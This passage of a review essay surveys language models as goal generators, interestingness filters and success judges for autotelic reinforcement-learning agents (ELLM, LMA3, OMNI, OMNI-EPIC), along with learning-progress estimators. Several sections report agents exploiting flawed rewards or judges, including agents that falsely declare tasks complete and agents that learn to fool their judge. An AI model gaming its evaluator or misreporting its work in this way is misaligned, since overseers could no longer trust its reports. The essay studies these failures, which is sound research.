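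In Crafter, Codex's worst omission was that it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which an agent needs to mine stone. The agent can ignore a bad suggestion or waste a little time on it, but it never earns a reward for an essential skill that Codex fails to suggest. This gap is harder to predict than IMAGINE's missing flower goals, because Codex could produce the word "pickaxe". Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward or telling the model what the agent has already achieved.

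### LMA3 gives one model three jobs

According to *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, ELLM has two basic limits. It can reward only what its captioner can describe, and only goals visible at a single moment. For example, it can't reward "Bring the onion to the counter after you've opened and closed the dishwasher", because that goal depends on the order of events.

LMA3, the paper's agent, plays CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven ingredients and four tools. The game describes everything in words, so the agent needs no captioner. Each episode lasts 25 steps and starts from the same arrangement, and the same actions always have the same results. One language model, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), does three jobs, each with its own prompt.

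- As the *relabeller*, it reads the transcript of an episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one.
- As the *goal generator*, it reads the previous transcript and a list of up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, then invents a larger goal and breaks it into two to four goals from the list.
- As the *judge*, it reads the transcript and a list of goals, and decides whether and when the agent achieved each one.

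The agent begins with random actions and no goals. For its first 4,000 episodes, it practises goals that the relabeller has found, and after that its goals come from the goal generator. One invented goal was to rearrange the yellow apple and the yellow potato inside the kitchen cupboard. The model split this into smaller goals of picking up each item and putting each in the cupboard. The judge then checks whether the agent reached the main goal, each smaller goal and each goal on the relabeller's list.

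Learning is much simpler than in ELLM. For each goal, the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions that has achieved it, and to pursue a larger goal it plays several sequences in a row. It explores by sometimes cutting the last sequence short and filling the remaining steps with random actions, favouring ones it has rarely tried. This works because the kitchen never changes. The researchers chose this method to save money, accepting that the agent's skills would not carry over to a different kitchen. Even so, the experiments took 550,000 calls to the model and cost about $4,400.

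### Nine thousand goals in one kitchen

LMA3 found about 9,000 different goals in 10,000 episodes. They ranged from simple ones, such as "slice a yellow potato", to more abstract or unusual ones, such as "waste food" and "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish". Unlike IMAGINE, LMA3 used words outside the game's vocabulary.

The number of goals overstates how many things the agent learned to do, since "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" count as two goals. The researchers also counted the different verbs that began the goals, though this count also treats synonyms as different. The relabeller's goals were diverse, but nearly all of the goal generator's larger goals were recipes, which the researchers attributed to the environment being only a kitchen.

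The researchers removed parts of the system to see which ones produced the variety. Removing the goal generator made only a small difference. Changing the examples in the relabeller's prompt had a much larger effect. With plain examples, such as "roast a white onion", the agent found far fewer goals than with examples such as "use the oven for the second time". Variety also fell sharply when the prompts no longer asked the model to reason before answering. The researchers never gave the agent a goal, but the few sentences they wrote strongly influenced what it tried to do.

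To check whether the agent had learned anything people would want, the researchers wrote 69 goals of their own, such as "fry the red apple", along with exact tests for them. LMA3 never saw this list, but when the researchers ran the tests on its stored action sequences, they found a sequence for 98% of the goals. The agent had not always labeled these sequences correctly. The version without a goal generator also reached 98%, so random actions and good labels were enough to reach almost all of these goals in this small kitchen.

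The researchers tested the judge on 100 episodes that people had labelled. It rejected 9% of real successes and accepted 9% of failures. When success is rare, these error rates can make most of the reported successes false. Suppose an agent attempts a hard new goal 1,000 times and succeeds 50 times. The judge would accept about 46 of the successes and about 86 of the 950 failures, so roughly two thirds of the successes it reported would be false.

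LMA3 could make this worse by keeping the shortest accepted sequence for each goal, because a short sequence that the judge wrongly accepts replaces a longer one that works. The judge and the relabeller are also the same model, so they may make the same errors on a transcript, and the judge would then miss the relabeller's mistakes.

The prompts themselves contain mistakes of this kind. In one worked example, the relabeller's answer gives step 84 as the point where the player cuts a potato, but in the transcript the player picks up the potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85. An agent that stored the sequence up to step 84 would leave out the cut.

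### What similarity misses and what a judge can read

Once the captions exist, comparing two vectors takes almost no compute. But similarity depends heavily on shared words and topics, and a small change in wording can reverse what a goal requires. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a rewording that kept its meaning and 0.98 to its negation.

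In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested reward models that use cosine similarity to compare images or video of an agent's behaviour directly with written instructions. They took matching pairs and made them mismatch by adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two tasks, or cutting the recording off after the first task. The scores stayed high in every case. An agent could therefore earn most of the reward for "turn off the machinery, then perform maintenance" by doing the maintenance first.

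A variant of ELLM used instructions from experts in place of a language model's suggestions. In Crafter, agents trained with it scored 10.8, compared with 19.7 for an agent rewarded for novelty and 16.8 for an agent with no extra reward. Similarity rewards could thus be worse than no extra reward. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs.

Huang and colleagues attribute ELLM's better results to its easier setting, in which the reward came from the game's internal state. Their point about the captions is fair, but they also describe the game's action space as reduced, when Du and colleagues had made it much larger. The results most plausibly differ because ELLM compared short goals with exact captions in nearly the same vocabulary, while Huang and colleagues' models had to interpret the screen.

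In another experiment, Huang and colleagues started with exact rewards and corrupted them. Some agents missed a share of the rewards they had earned, while others received all of theirs plus small rewards for reaching irrelevant places. The false rewards did more damage because they draw the agent towards the wrong behaviour, whereas an agent that misses some rewards can still learn from the rest. The researchers' remedy is to give a reward only once, require a high similarity, and give less for instructions that the agent seems to satisfy constantly. This helped considerably in a maze-like grid world but lowered the score of the ELLM variant in Crafter, unless they combined it with a novelty reward.

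More recent text encoders have not solved the problem by themselves. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) examined software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One safeguard approved a change from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" with a similarity of 0.96. Frias tested nine encoder set-ups at five thresholds taken from existing software or vendors' advice. Balanced accuracy never exceeded 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5.

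Encoders seem to capture some information about negation. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, but they change most of the words when they paraphrase it. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. The study is small, with ten pairs of texts per condition, but it suggests that a single fixed threshold is a poor way to use this information.

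A language model that judges whole transcripts can handle goals that similarity can't. It can check whether the agent opened the dishwasher before moving the onion, count how often the agent used the oven, and decide whether a carrot is an orange ingredient. It takes far more compute per decision, and its mistakes are mostly about facts, such as the step at which something happened. Similarity is probably good enough for short goals and exact captions, but it isn't good enough for goals like LMA3's.

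### How reliably current models judge

LMA3's judge had the advantage of a complete written record of what happened. Most later measurements involve agents that use websites, phones and computers, where a judge usually has to infer what happened from screenshots and lists of actions.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and Kazemnejad, 2025), the first large comparison of language-model judges, collected 1,302 attempts at web tasks, each reviewed by an expert. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the successes each judge reported were false. Hand-written rules, by contrast, missed real successes.

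Language models that judge attempts tend to err on the side of approval. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) found this "agreement bias" across more than 13 families of models, and giving the models more time to reason did not remove it. Having the model describe what good behaviour would look like before it assessed the attempt raised the detection of failures by 25 percentage points.

An agent's own account of its work can also mislead a judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that declare a task complete when it isn't. In simulated customer-service conversations, the judges appeared to rely on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. LMA3 avoids this problem because its transcripts contain only actions and the game's replies. Agents that are language models usually also write about what they are doing, and a judge may rely on those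 comments.

Careful design can bring a judge close to human reliability. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge on GPT-5.2 that agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. It accepted between 1% and 8% of failures as successes, while two older judges accepted at least 22% and 45%. The older judges ran on older models, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to their design.

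The judge writes a list of criteria from the task alone, before it sees the attempt, because a model that produces the criteria and the score in one request tends to tailor the criteria to what the agent did. The judge then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. Writing good criteria accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

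A simple judge can also do well with a good model. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 attempts at phone tasks. The best combination, Gemini 3 Flash given the task, the list of actions and a sample of the screenshots, matched the human verdict 90.9% of the time. Two people judging separately agreed 88.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. A method that worked mainly from text, as LMA3's judge does, matched the human verdict between 79.0% and 88.2% of the time, depending on the model. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

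Recent models can still judge poorly from a plain prompt. In *VeriCUA* (October 2026), an ordinary image-based judge accepted 15% of failures on a set of phone tasks, 28% on general computer tasks and 25% on scientific software. The paper's own system inspects the application before deciding, for example by checking whether a file exists. This roughly halved the rate on the first two sets, to 8% and 14%, although the system declined to decide in about a fifth of cases.

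The best judges of 2026 score close to the 91% that LMA3's judge did in 2023, but they judge tasks in real applications from incomplete evidence, while LMA3's judge had a full transcript of one small kitchen. Researchers also know much more about the mistakes judges make. However, the tasks in the web, phone and computer benchmarks come from test sets for digital assistants and usually have a fairly clear outcome. Nobody has tested current judges on a large set of goals that an agent invented for itself, where even people might disagree about what counts as "waste food".

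An imperfect judge can still train a capable agent. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), agents rewarded only by an image-reading model also improved on the true reward, and did not learn to exploit the model's errors in the training time available. An agent that trains for longer and keeps inventing goals has more chances to find those errors. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds at 50 of 1,000 attempts and the judge accepts 9% of failures, so about two thirds of the accepted attempts are false successes. Rosset and colleagues report rates from 1% to 8%. At 1%, the false share would fall to about one in six, but at 8% it would still be above 60%.

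## Language models that judge which tasks are interesting

An agent with a long list of goals has to decide which to practise. ELLM's language model suggested goals without knowing what the agent had already learned. An agent can instead choose by learning progress, but then it can spend a very long time on trivial goals. In a kitchen, it could learn to lay the fork to the left of the plate, then to the right, then a centimetre further away, and so on without end, making a little progress with each new arrangement. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) consider this the weak point of open-ended learning. They propose using a language model as a "model of interestingness" to judge which tasks people would find worth learning next.

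Earlier researchers tried to write formulas for how interesting a task is, usually by measuring novelty or diversity. Zhang and colleagues object that such formulas are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, an agent rewarded for novelty can get stuck watching a noisy television because the noise is always new. People can often recognise an interesting task without being able to define one, and Zhang and colleagues think that a model trained on human writing has picked up some of this ability.

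### From progress to a practice schedule

OMNI gives each task a weight that grows with its learning progress. The language model then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones. OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and divides all the weights by their sum to turn them into probabilities.

Suppose three tasks have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model calls the second one boring. Its weight drops to 0.0003, the sum is 0.4003, and the probabilities are

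0.3 / 0.4003 ≈ 0.749, 0.0003 / 0.4003 ≈ 0.001 and 0.1 / 0.4003 ≈ 0.250.

Without the language model, the agent would spend 43% of its practice on each of the first two tasks and 14% on the third. With it, the agent attempts the boring task about once in 1,300 tries.

OMNI first puts the task at which the agent succeeds most often, say "collect wood", on the interesting list. It then prompts the language model to judge which other tasks are interesting, given that the agent already does this one well. The model might reject "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood". OMNI next adds the remaining task with the highest success rate, perhaps "place table", and prompts the model again, repeating this until it has sorted every task. "Interesting" therefore means roughly "not a variation of something already on the list". A task that the agent has fully mastered can also be on the list, but the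 agent rarely practises it because learning progress on it is close to zero.

As with ELLM's suggestions, leaving out a useful task does more harm than including a useless one, because the agent rarely attempts a task that the model labels boring. But OMNI repeats the sorting as the agent improves, so a task labeled boring can later be labeled interesting.

### What the agents learned in Crafter and BabyAI

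Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies, using GPT-3 to judge which tasks were interesting. They labelled 15 of the game's tasks, such as "make stone pickaxe", as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks that only changed a number, such as "collect 7 coal", and 1,023 impossible ones, at which the agent failed by definition. The second test was in BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each BabyAI task is a chain of one to five instructions drawn from four types, which makes 1,364 tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran each method ten times for 100 million steps and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

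| Median number of tasks learned | OMNI | Learning progress only | Uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 82 | 55 | 4 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Learning progress accounts for the largest jump, from 4 tasks to 55, because it steers the agent away from impossible tasks. The language model then filters out the boring ones. If all 105 possible tasks showed equal progress, the 15 interesting ones would get 14% of the practice without this filter and over 99% with it.

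OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, around 68 compared with 46, although they hardly practised them. An agent that has learned the basic skill well can probably do most of these repeats without practising them separately. This supports the idea that practising minor variations is a poor use of time, at least in Crafter.

In BabyAI, OMNI's gains were small in absolute terms. Average success over all 1,364 tasks was 0.75% with OMNI and 0.59% with learning progress alone, because most of the long chains were far too difficult for any of the agents.

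### Who decided what was interesting

The experiment shows that GPT-3 can recognise the kind of repetition the designers had in mind, but not that it shares people's tastes, because the designers fixed in advance which Crafter tasks were interesting. They also told GPT-3 what to look for. In each of the Crafter prompt's three worked examples, the tasks marked uninteresting are the one the player already does well and the same task with a different number.

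Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with an "oracle", a hand-written rule that encoded the designers' judgment of which tasks are interesting. In BabyAI, only the single-instruction tasks counted as interesting under this rule. Agents guided by the language model did about as well as agents guided by the oracle, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models capture key aspects of what people typically find interesting, but they did not ask people for their judgments. *SENSEI* (2025), a later system, uses a model that reads images to judge what is interesting, and it has the same type of oracle. In a simulated desk scene, the oracle's rules count a state as interesting if, for example, a drawer is open or the gripper is almost touching a block. These rules essentially cover the benchmark's own tasks.

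A much simpler method did as well as OMNI in the main Crafter setting, with no significant difference between them over ten shorter runs. It turned each task description into a vector, grouped similar vectors into clusters, and treated a task as boring if it fell into the same cluster as one already on the interesting list. A language model may therefore be unnecessary for spotting boring tasks like "collect 2 wood".

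OMNI's language model did significantly better than the clustering method when the researchers added 105 compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". Each joins two interesting tasks, and the researchers considered the compounds boring. After 30 million steps, OMNI's agents had learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 with the oracle. The clustering method tends to overrate compounds, whose descriptions are long and unusual, and to underrate "collect coal", which reads much like "collect wood". This result is better evidence of the language model's judgement than the main experiment, because none of the three examples in the published prompt involves a compound.

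Synonyms caused OMNI more trouble. The researchers added tasks such as "gather wood", which has the same success condition as "collect wood". GPT-3 called these boring, as a person probably would. But the agent received each task as a set of unrelated word codes, which didn't show that *gather* and *collect* mean the same thing, so it had to learn "gather wood" from scratch. Over all tasks, OMNI's agents learned 307, hardly more than the 302 learned by agents whose tasks were chosen by progress alone, while the oracle's agents learned 389. The researchers then added to the prompt that the agent didn't understand language and treated synonyms as completely different. GPT-3 changed its answers, and the agents learned 393 tasks.

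The repair was easy because the researchers had built the agent and had an oracle to compare with, so they knew what was wrong. The language model's judgement was wrong for this agent, though it would have been sensible for a human learner. In a larger world, it could be hard to tell which of the model's judgements are wrong in this way.

### Tasks without a list

All these experiments start from a fixed list. To drop the list, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the tasks itself, together with code that checks them. The setting was a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional simulator. GPT-4 received one list of tasks the agent did well and another of tasks it had tried without success. It then proposed three new tasks that should be both learnable and interesting, first in English and then as a sequence of states that the kitchen had to pass through. In simplified form, "pick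 up an apple, then put it down" becomes

```
[Apple isPickedUp: True], [Apple isPickedUp: False]
```

The simulator can check each state exactly, but as with any goal program, the code may not match the sentence. One of GPT-4's proposals in the paper is "Slice the potato with the knife". Its code requires the potato to be visible, then the knife to be visible, and then the potato to be sliced, but it doesn't require the agent to hold the knife.

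OMNI's agents learned a median of 13 tasks in a million steps, with a task this time counted as learned if its success rate was above 60%. Agents that drew random tasks and favoured those with high learning progress learned 2, and agents that sampled random tasks uniformly learned none. Each method was tested on the tasks it had produced itself, because there is no common list to test on.

The comparison does not separate the effect of interest from that of difficulty. The random tasks could require up to ten states in a row, and most were too hard. GPT-4 was instructed to propose interesting tasks of suitable difficulty, and it had information about what the agent could do. The agents given GPT-4's tasks may have learned more only because those tasks were easier. A fairer control would have used GPT-4 to propose learnable tasks, with no mention of interest in its instructions.

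### Generating the environment as well

A fixed environment, such as a kitchen, eventually runs out of new tasks, so *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) has the language model write the environment too. The system generates Python code for a physics simulator. The code specifies the objects, how they move, the reward, the conditions for ending an episode and a separate test of success.

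1. The system picks a past task at random from its archive, retrieves the most similar ones, both learned and failed, and asks a language model for a new task that is learnable and interesting.
2. A language model turns the description into code. If the code doesn't run, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. A second model of interestingness compares the new task with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it if it adds too little.
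4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
5. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If not, the system revises the environment or the reward and lets the agent try again, and after several failures it files the task as failed.

The second check is needed because the archive soon becomes too large for a model to read at once. Faldor and colleagues compare this to how a researcher gets an idea from a few papers, then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

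In five short runs with training, the agent was a simulated R2D2 robot that could drive, turn and jump. In the run the paper presents, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected 1. After agents crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system combined the two, and an agent learned the combination too. When an agent failed on an obstacle course, the system made one with fewer obstacles.

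The success test is the weak part. Fifty people watched the agents and agreed with the test's results 72.7% of the time, so it was probably wrong on a fair number of tasks. A false success has lasting effects because the task stays in the archive as a basis for harder ones.

The code for one task shows how this can happen. In the description, the robot must clean up a construction site by picking up 15 pieces of debris, carrying them one at a time and placing each in the correct bin. The code counts a piece as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once the piece then touches the correct bin, which is a solid block. Nothing enforces the limit of one piece at a time. A robot could pass the task by shoving all the debris against the bins and driving back to the start. Faldor and colleagues argue that a success test is less open to exploitation than a reward function because the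 agent doesn't train on it. But this task's success test relies on the reward function's record of which pieces are in place, so the same shortcut would pass it. The task comes from a long run without any training, so no agent attempted it.

For that long run of 200 cycles, Faldor and colleagues assumed that agents would master every task. Starting from three seed tasks, none with moving objects, the system produced football matches, rescues in two-storey buildings and deliveries across moving platforms. To measure variety, they turned each task's description and code into a vector, projected the vectors onto a plane and counted the grid squares the tasks occupied. Over three runs per version, the full system filled significantly more squares than versions without the archive or without the models of interestingness.

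This is decent evidence that asking for interesting tasks makes the output more varied, though it measures variety in text and code. The earlier Crafter experiment showed that such vectors can make an unusual description look like a new skill. A second measure counted the tasks that an agent had learned and that a language model judged interesting compared with those already solved. The full system did best again, but this result is partly circular, because the system had already used a similar judgement to choose which tasks to keep. Each task had its own specialist agent, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that the skills generalise across tasks.

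*Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* (2024) trains a single agent on all its goals instead. A language model writes each goal as code for a reward function, but the system chooses goals for learnability and estimated difficulty, and the agent practises them according to its learning progress. Preliminary experiments suggest that a higher proportion of its goals are learnable than in an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC, as one would expect given how it chooses them. This result does not show whether its goals are also more repetitive.

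### How the models' taste compares with people's

OMNI's premise is that language models have learned human notions of what is interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* that nobody had validated this by comparing the goals models choose with those people choose. Three recent studies make related comparisons, and the models do best when they only have to rate tasks.

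Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with some college mathematics and 12 language models to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. The figure for two halves of the human sample was 0.72, so the best models predicted average opinion about as well as other people did. However, the study used only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", should be easy for anyone to rate.

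The models were much worse at reproducing how much people disagree. Mishra and colleagues measured how far a model's ratings would have to shift, on a scale of 0 to 100, to match the spread of human ratings. Two halves of the human sample differed by 9.5 points. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points away, and the others ranged from 15.6 to 21.9. Pooling ratings from several models reduced the distance to about 9 points on problems the researchers had not used to choose the pool. OMNI used one model in each experiment, so pooling would be an easy improvement to try.

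The models' interest ratings also tended to track their difficulty ratings more closely than people's did. The squared correlation between the two was 0.47 for the average person and 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. If this carries over to other kinds of task, a model of interestingness may favour tasks because they are hard. In OMNI, the weight for learning progress would correct some of this, since an agent makes no progress on tasks far beyond its ability. A system that relies only on the language model to propose tasks would lack this correction.

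Choosing goals over time is a harder test. Molinaro and colleagues used a game in which the player repeatedly picks one of six potions and tries to work out its recipe. Recipes take two or four ingredients, and some build on others. The 175 human participants earned nothing extra for learning the recipes and didn't know they would be tested on them. They still worked through the potions, often rehearsing them in cycles, and got 64% of the test questions right. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed potions successfully more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they kept returning to recipes they had already solved. Most models repeated goals more than people did, and runs of the same model varied less than people did.

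Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with a preference for easy potions and a tendency to repeat a goal that were both close to people's, though it spread its choices over the potions less evenly. Its test score was nearly perfect. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but prompting the models to reason step by step changed their choices of goal only slightly. Testing GPT-5.4, a later model, on the original on-screen version did not change the conclusions.

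These results don't transfer directly to OMNI. A model that keeps brewing the same potion could still be a good filter, because OMNI uses it only to judge whether a task adds anything to what another agent can do, and learning progress already discourages practice on mastered tasks. The similarity between runs is more worrying, because if many agents take their goals from one model, they may all neglect the same things.

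Language models favor an even narrower range of tasks when they invent the tasks themselves. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave 176 people and GPT-4o a list of objects in a living room and asked for ways to pass the time. When GPT-4o also received a participant's values and thinking style, 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic activities. Only 5% were relaxation or household activities, compared with 32% of people's tasks. When another person was in the room, 58% of people's tasks involved more than one player, but only 24% of GPT-4o's did. Yet independent raters found GPT-4o's tasks more novel and more fun than people's. Rating how interesting each task seems on its own would therefore miss the narrowness of the whole set.

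GPT-4o is an old model, and passing the time is different from learning skills. A detailed prompt can also counteract such habits. OMNI-EPIC's tasks were thoroughly physical because the prompt described a robot and a physics simulator, and its archive discouraged the model from proposing the same task twice. But the archive only helps against repetition that the model can recognise, and it won't add household chores if the model never proposes any.

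The model's judgments may also be culturally skewed, because it learns what is worth doing from people who write a lot online, and they don't represent everyone. None of the three studies was designed to measure this. Their participants were mostly students or fluent English speakers recruited online, so even a close match between the model's judgments and theirs would be weak evidence about what people elsewhere find worth learning.

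It's also unclear whether an agent should choose the goals people would choose. Molinaro and colleagues note that matching human choices isn't always desirable, and in their game Gemini 2.5 Pro learned more than the average person did. The synonym tasks in Crafter are the clearest case of a humanlike judgement holding an agent back. Zhang and colleagues expect other failures once a system optimises hard for a model's approval, and they suggest correcting the model with regular human feedback. That would bring its judgements closer to people's, but it would not by itself have corrected GPT-3's assumption that the agent knew what *gather* means. Correcting that would require feedback based on how well agents learn. One could train agents on tasks chosen by people, by a language model and by a plain filter for repeats, and then test all of them on the same unfamiliar tasks, but neither OMNI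 paper includes that experiment.

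## Estimating learning progress over a large set of language goals

OMNI uses a language model to filter boring tasks out of a practice schedule, but the schedule itself is based on learning progress. An agent can measure its progress on a hundred goals by testing itself regularly, but not on a hundred thousand, and an agent that writes its goals as sentences can easily have that many.

### Why progress is a better guide than difficulty or novelty

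*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga et al., 2021) uses a simple case to show why the choice of goals matters. Suppose N tasks form a chain, and an agent that has mastered one task is ready to learn only the next. If it picks tasks at random, on average only one attempt in N goes to a task it can learn, so with a thousand tasks it wastes 999 of every thousand attempts.

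Novelty is a poor guide for choosing the next task, because random noise, such as television static, is always new. A common alternative is to practise goals of medium difficulty, such as those the agent achieves between 10% and 90% of the time. But a medium success rate can also mean that the outcome depends on luck. In Minecraft, for example, an agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of episodes, an agent that has learned the task perfectly still succeeds only 20% of the time, and a rule based on difficulty would keep it practising forever. Some methods instead use regret, the gap between the agent's best result on a task and its average. Regret has a similar flaw, because one lucky attempt can keep the gap wide when there is nothing left to learn. In both cases the success rate has stopped changing, so learning progress is zero, and an agent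 that chooses tasks by learning progress moves on.

Ideally, the agent would choose goals by future progress. If Pₜ(g) is its probability of success on goal g after t episodes, the value of practising g for another k episodes is

Pₜ₊ₖ(g) − Pₜ(g).

To measure how much the agent would gain from practising each goal, researchers would have to train a separate copy of it on each one. Most methods therefore use past progress, Pₜ(g) − Pₜ₋ₖ(g), and assume that a goal that has recently become easier will continue to become easier. This assumption fails at both ends of a learning curve. When the agent has just mastered a goal, past progress is still high, but this leads to only a little extra practice. Before the first success, past progress is zero however much the agent could gain, so the agent may never practise the goal at all.

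### The classic estimator

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) had already used learning progress to choose among five Minecraft tasks, from finding a target in a single room to finding it in four rooms separated by lava and walls. The automatic schedule worked about as well as one written by hand, while an agent trained only on the last task made no progress. Kanitscheider and colleagues wanted a measure of learning progress reliable enough for a much harder problem. Their agent had five minutes to obtain a named Minecraft item, one of 107 ranging from dirt to diamond tools.

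The estimator keeps two running averages for each task. The fast average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new measurement of the success rate, and the slow average follows the fast one in the same way. The difference between them is the estimated progress. Suppose the fraction is 0.1 and the success rate jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. After ten measurements, the fast average is 0.33 and the slow one 0.15, so the estimated progress is about 0.17. After 50 measurements, both are close to 0.5 and the estimate has fallen to 0.01. The estimate lags behind the learning because both averages take time to respond.

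Before subtracting, Kanitscheider and colleagues pass both averages through the function

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)),

which stretches differences between low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes a rise of 0.19, while one from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes 0.02. This suits their aim of learning many tasks passably rather than a few tasks very well. It also partly makes up for the lag, since success rates are lowest when the agent has only just begun to learn a task.

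The function has a side effect on tasks that an agent sometimes completes by accident. If random actions succeed half the time, an improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 counts for only 0.03. Zhang and colleagues corrected this in OMNI by first measuring the success rate of random actions, p_random, and replacing each measured rate p with

(p − p_random) / (1 − p_random).

The same improvement now goes from 0 to 0.2 before the stretching, which turns it into a gain of 0.69. In ten shorter Crafter runs, agents with this correction learned significantly more tasks than agents without it.

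Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent obtained it more than 5% of the time when asked.

| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Bonus for collecting items it was not asked for | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 17 |
| At random | For any item | 43 |
| At random | Only for items it can't yet obtain reliably | About 70 |
| By absolute progress | Only for items it can't yet obtain reliably | 82 |
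| By improvement only | Only for items it can't yet obtain reliably | 79, with repeated collapses |

The bonus accounts for most of the gain. It lets an agent find a new item by chance while pursuing something else, and there is no progress to measure on that item until the agent finds it. Each row shows a single run because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though the researchers report that results varied little between runs.

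### Choosing the next goal, and counting losses as progress

Suppose an agent has three goals. On the first, its success rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. On the second it has stayed at 0.9, and on the third it has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. The absolute changes are 0.3, 0 and 0.2. If the agent chooses in proportion to these, the probabilities are 0.6, 0 and 0.4. Many systems also make a share of their choices at random, so that no goal disappears from practice. With a 20% share, the first goal's probability is

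0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.55,

and the other two come to about 0.07 and 0.39. If the agent stretched the success rates with f first, the figures would be about 0.66, 0.07 and 0.28.

The third goal gets more than a third of the practice because the agent is getting worse at it. If only improvements counted, that goal would get 7%, and the agent would probably go on forgetting. This happened in the last run in the table. When the agent improved at a surface task such as collecting saplings, it practised that task more, spent more time above ground and improved at other surface tasks too. Meanwhile it forgot how to mine, and the fall in its mining success did not lead it to practise mining again. Only 24 of the 107 items are found on the surface, so the number of items it could obtain dropped sharply before it rediscovered mining. It relearned quickly, which suggests that the network had kept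 much of the skill. With absolute progress, occasional practice of old tasks was enough to prevent these cycles. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) recommends the same change to models of human curiosity.

### Noise that looks like progress

Success rates fluctuate even when an agent isn't learning. Kanitscheider and colleagues analysed an estimator that compares n recent attempts with n attempts made a time Δt earlier. Its expected squared error is roughly

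2σ² / (nΔt²) + ¼(μ″)²Δt²,

where σ² is the variance of a single outcome and μ″ is the curvature of the learning curve. The first term comes from chance and shrinks as the gap Δt grows. The second grows with the gap, because a comparison with the distant past misses recent changes in the rate of learning. The best gap lies in between, and it is longer when attempts are few.

Taking absolute values causes another problem, because chance rises and chance falls both count as progress. Consider a goal that succeeds half the time whatever the agent does. With 20 attempts on each side of the comparison, its apparent progress averages about 0.13, which is more than half the real change on the third goal above. With 200 attempts on each side, it averages 0.04. So a weaker version of the noisy television problem remains, and it is worst for goals the agent has rarely tried.

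Errors by the judge of success, by contrast, shrink apparent progress but don't create any, as long as the error rates stay constant. If a judge accepts a share a of failures and rejects a share b of successes, a true success rate p appears as a + (1 − a − b)p. With LMA3's judge, which has error rates of 9% in both directions, an improvement of 0.3 would appear as about 0.25. Error rates that change with practice are more dangerous, because an agent that gradually learns to fool its judge appears to be making excellent progress, and the schedule then sends it back to the same goal. The Minecraft and Crafter experiments don't test for this, since the game determines whether the agent has succeeded.

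### Why large sets of goals need a different method

The most direct way to track progress is to pause practice regularly and test the agent on every goal. With 25,000 goals, testing each one just once after every 1,000 episodes of practice would take 25 times as many episodes as the practice itself, and a single attempt gives little information about the agent's success rate on a goal.

Recording only the outcomes of practice takes less computation. But an agent that practises 25,000 goals at random for 500,000 episodes tries each one about 20 times, which is too few for a good estimate. This method also misses transfer. An agent that has learned to grow carrots can probably grow tomatoes too, but its record for tomatoes still contains only old failures or nothing.

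Researchers can sort goals into groups, such as "grow a plant", and track the average result for each group. That requires an expert who knows in advance which goals belong together. It also hides differences within a group and ignores transfer between groups. Sorting is especially difficult with language goals because an agent can invent a goal that fits none of the groups.

### MAGELLAN predicts success from the sentence

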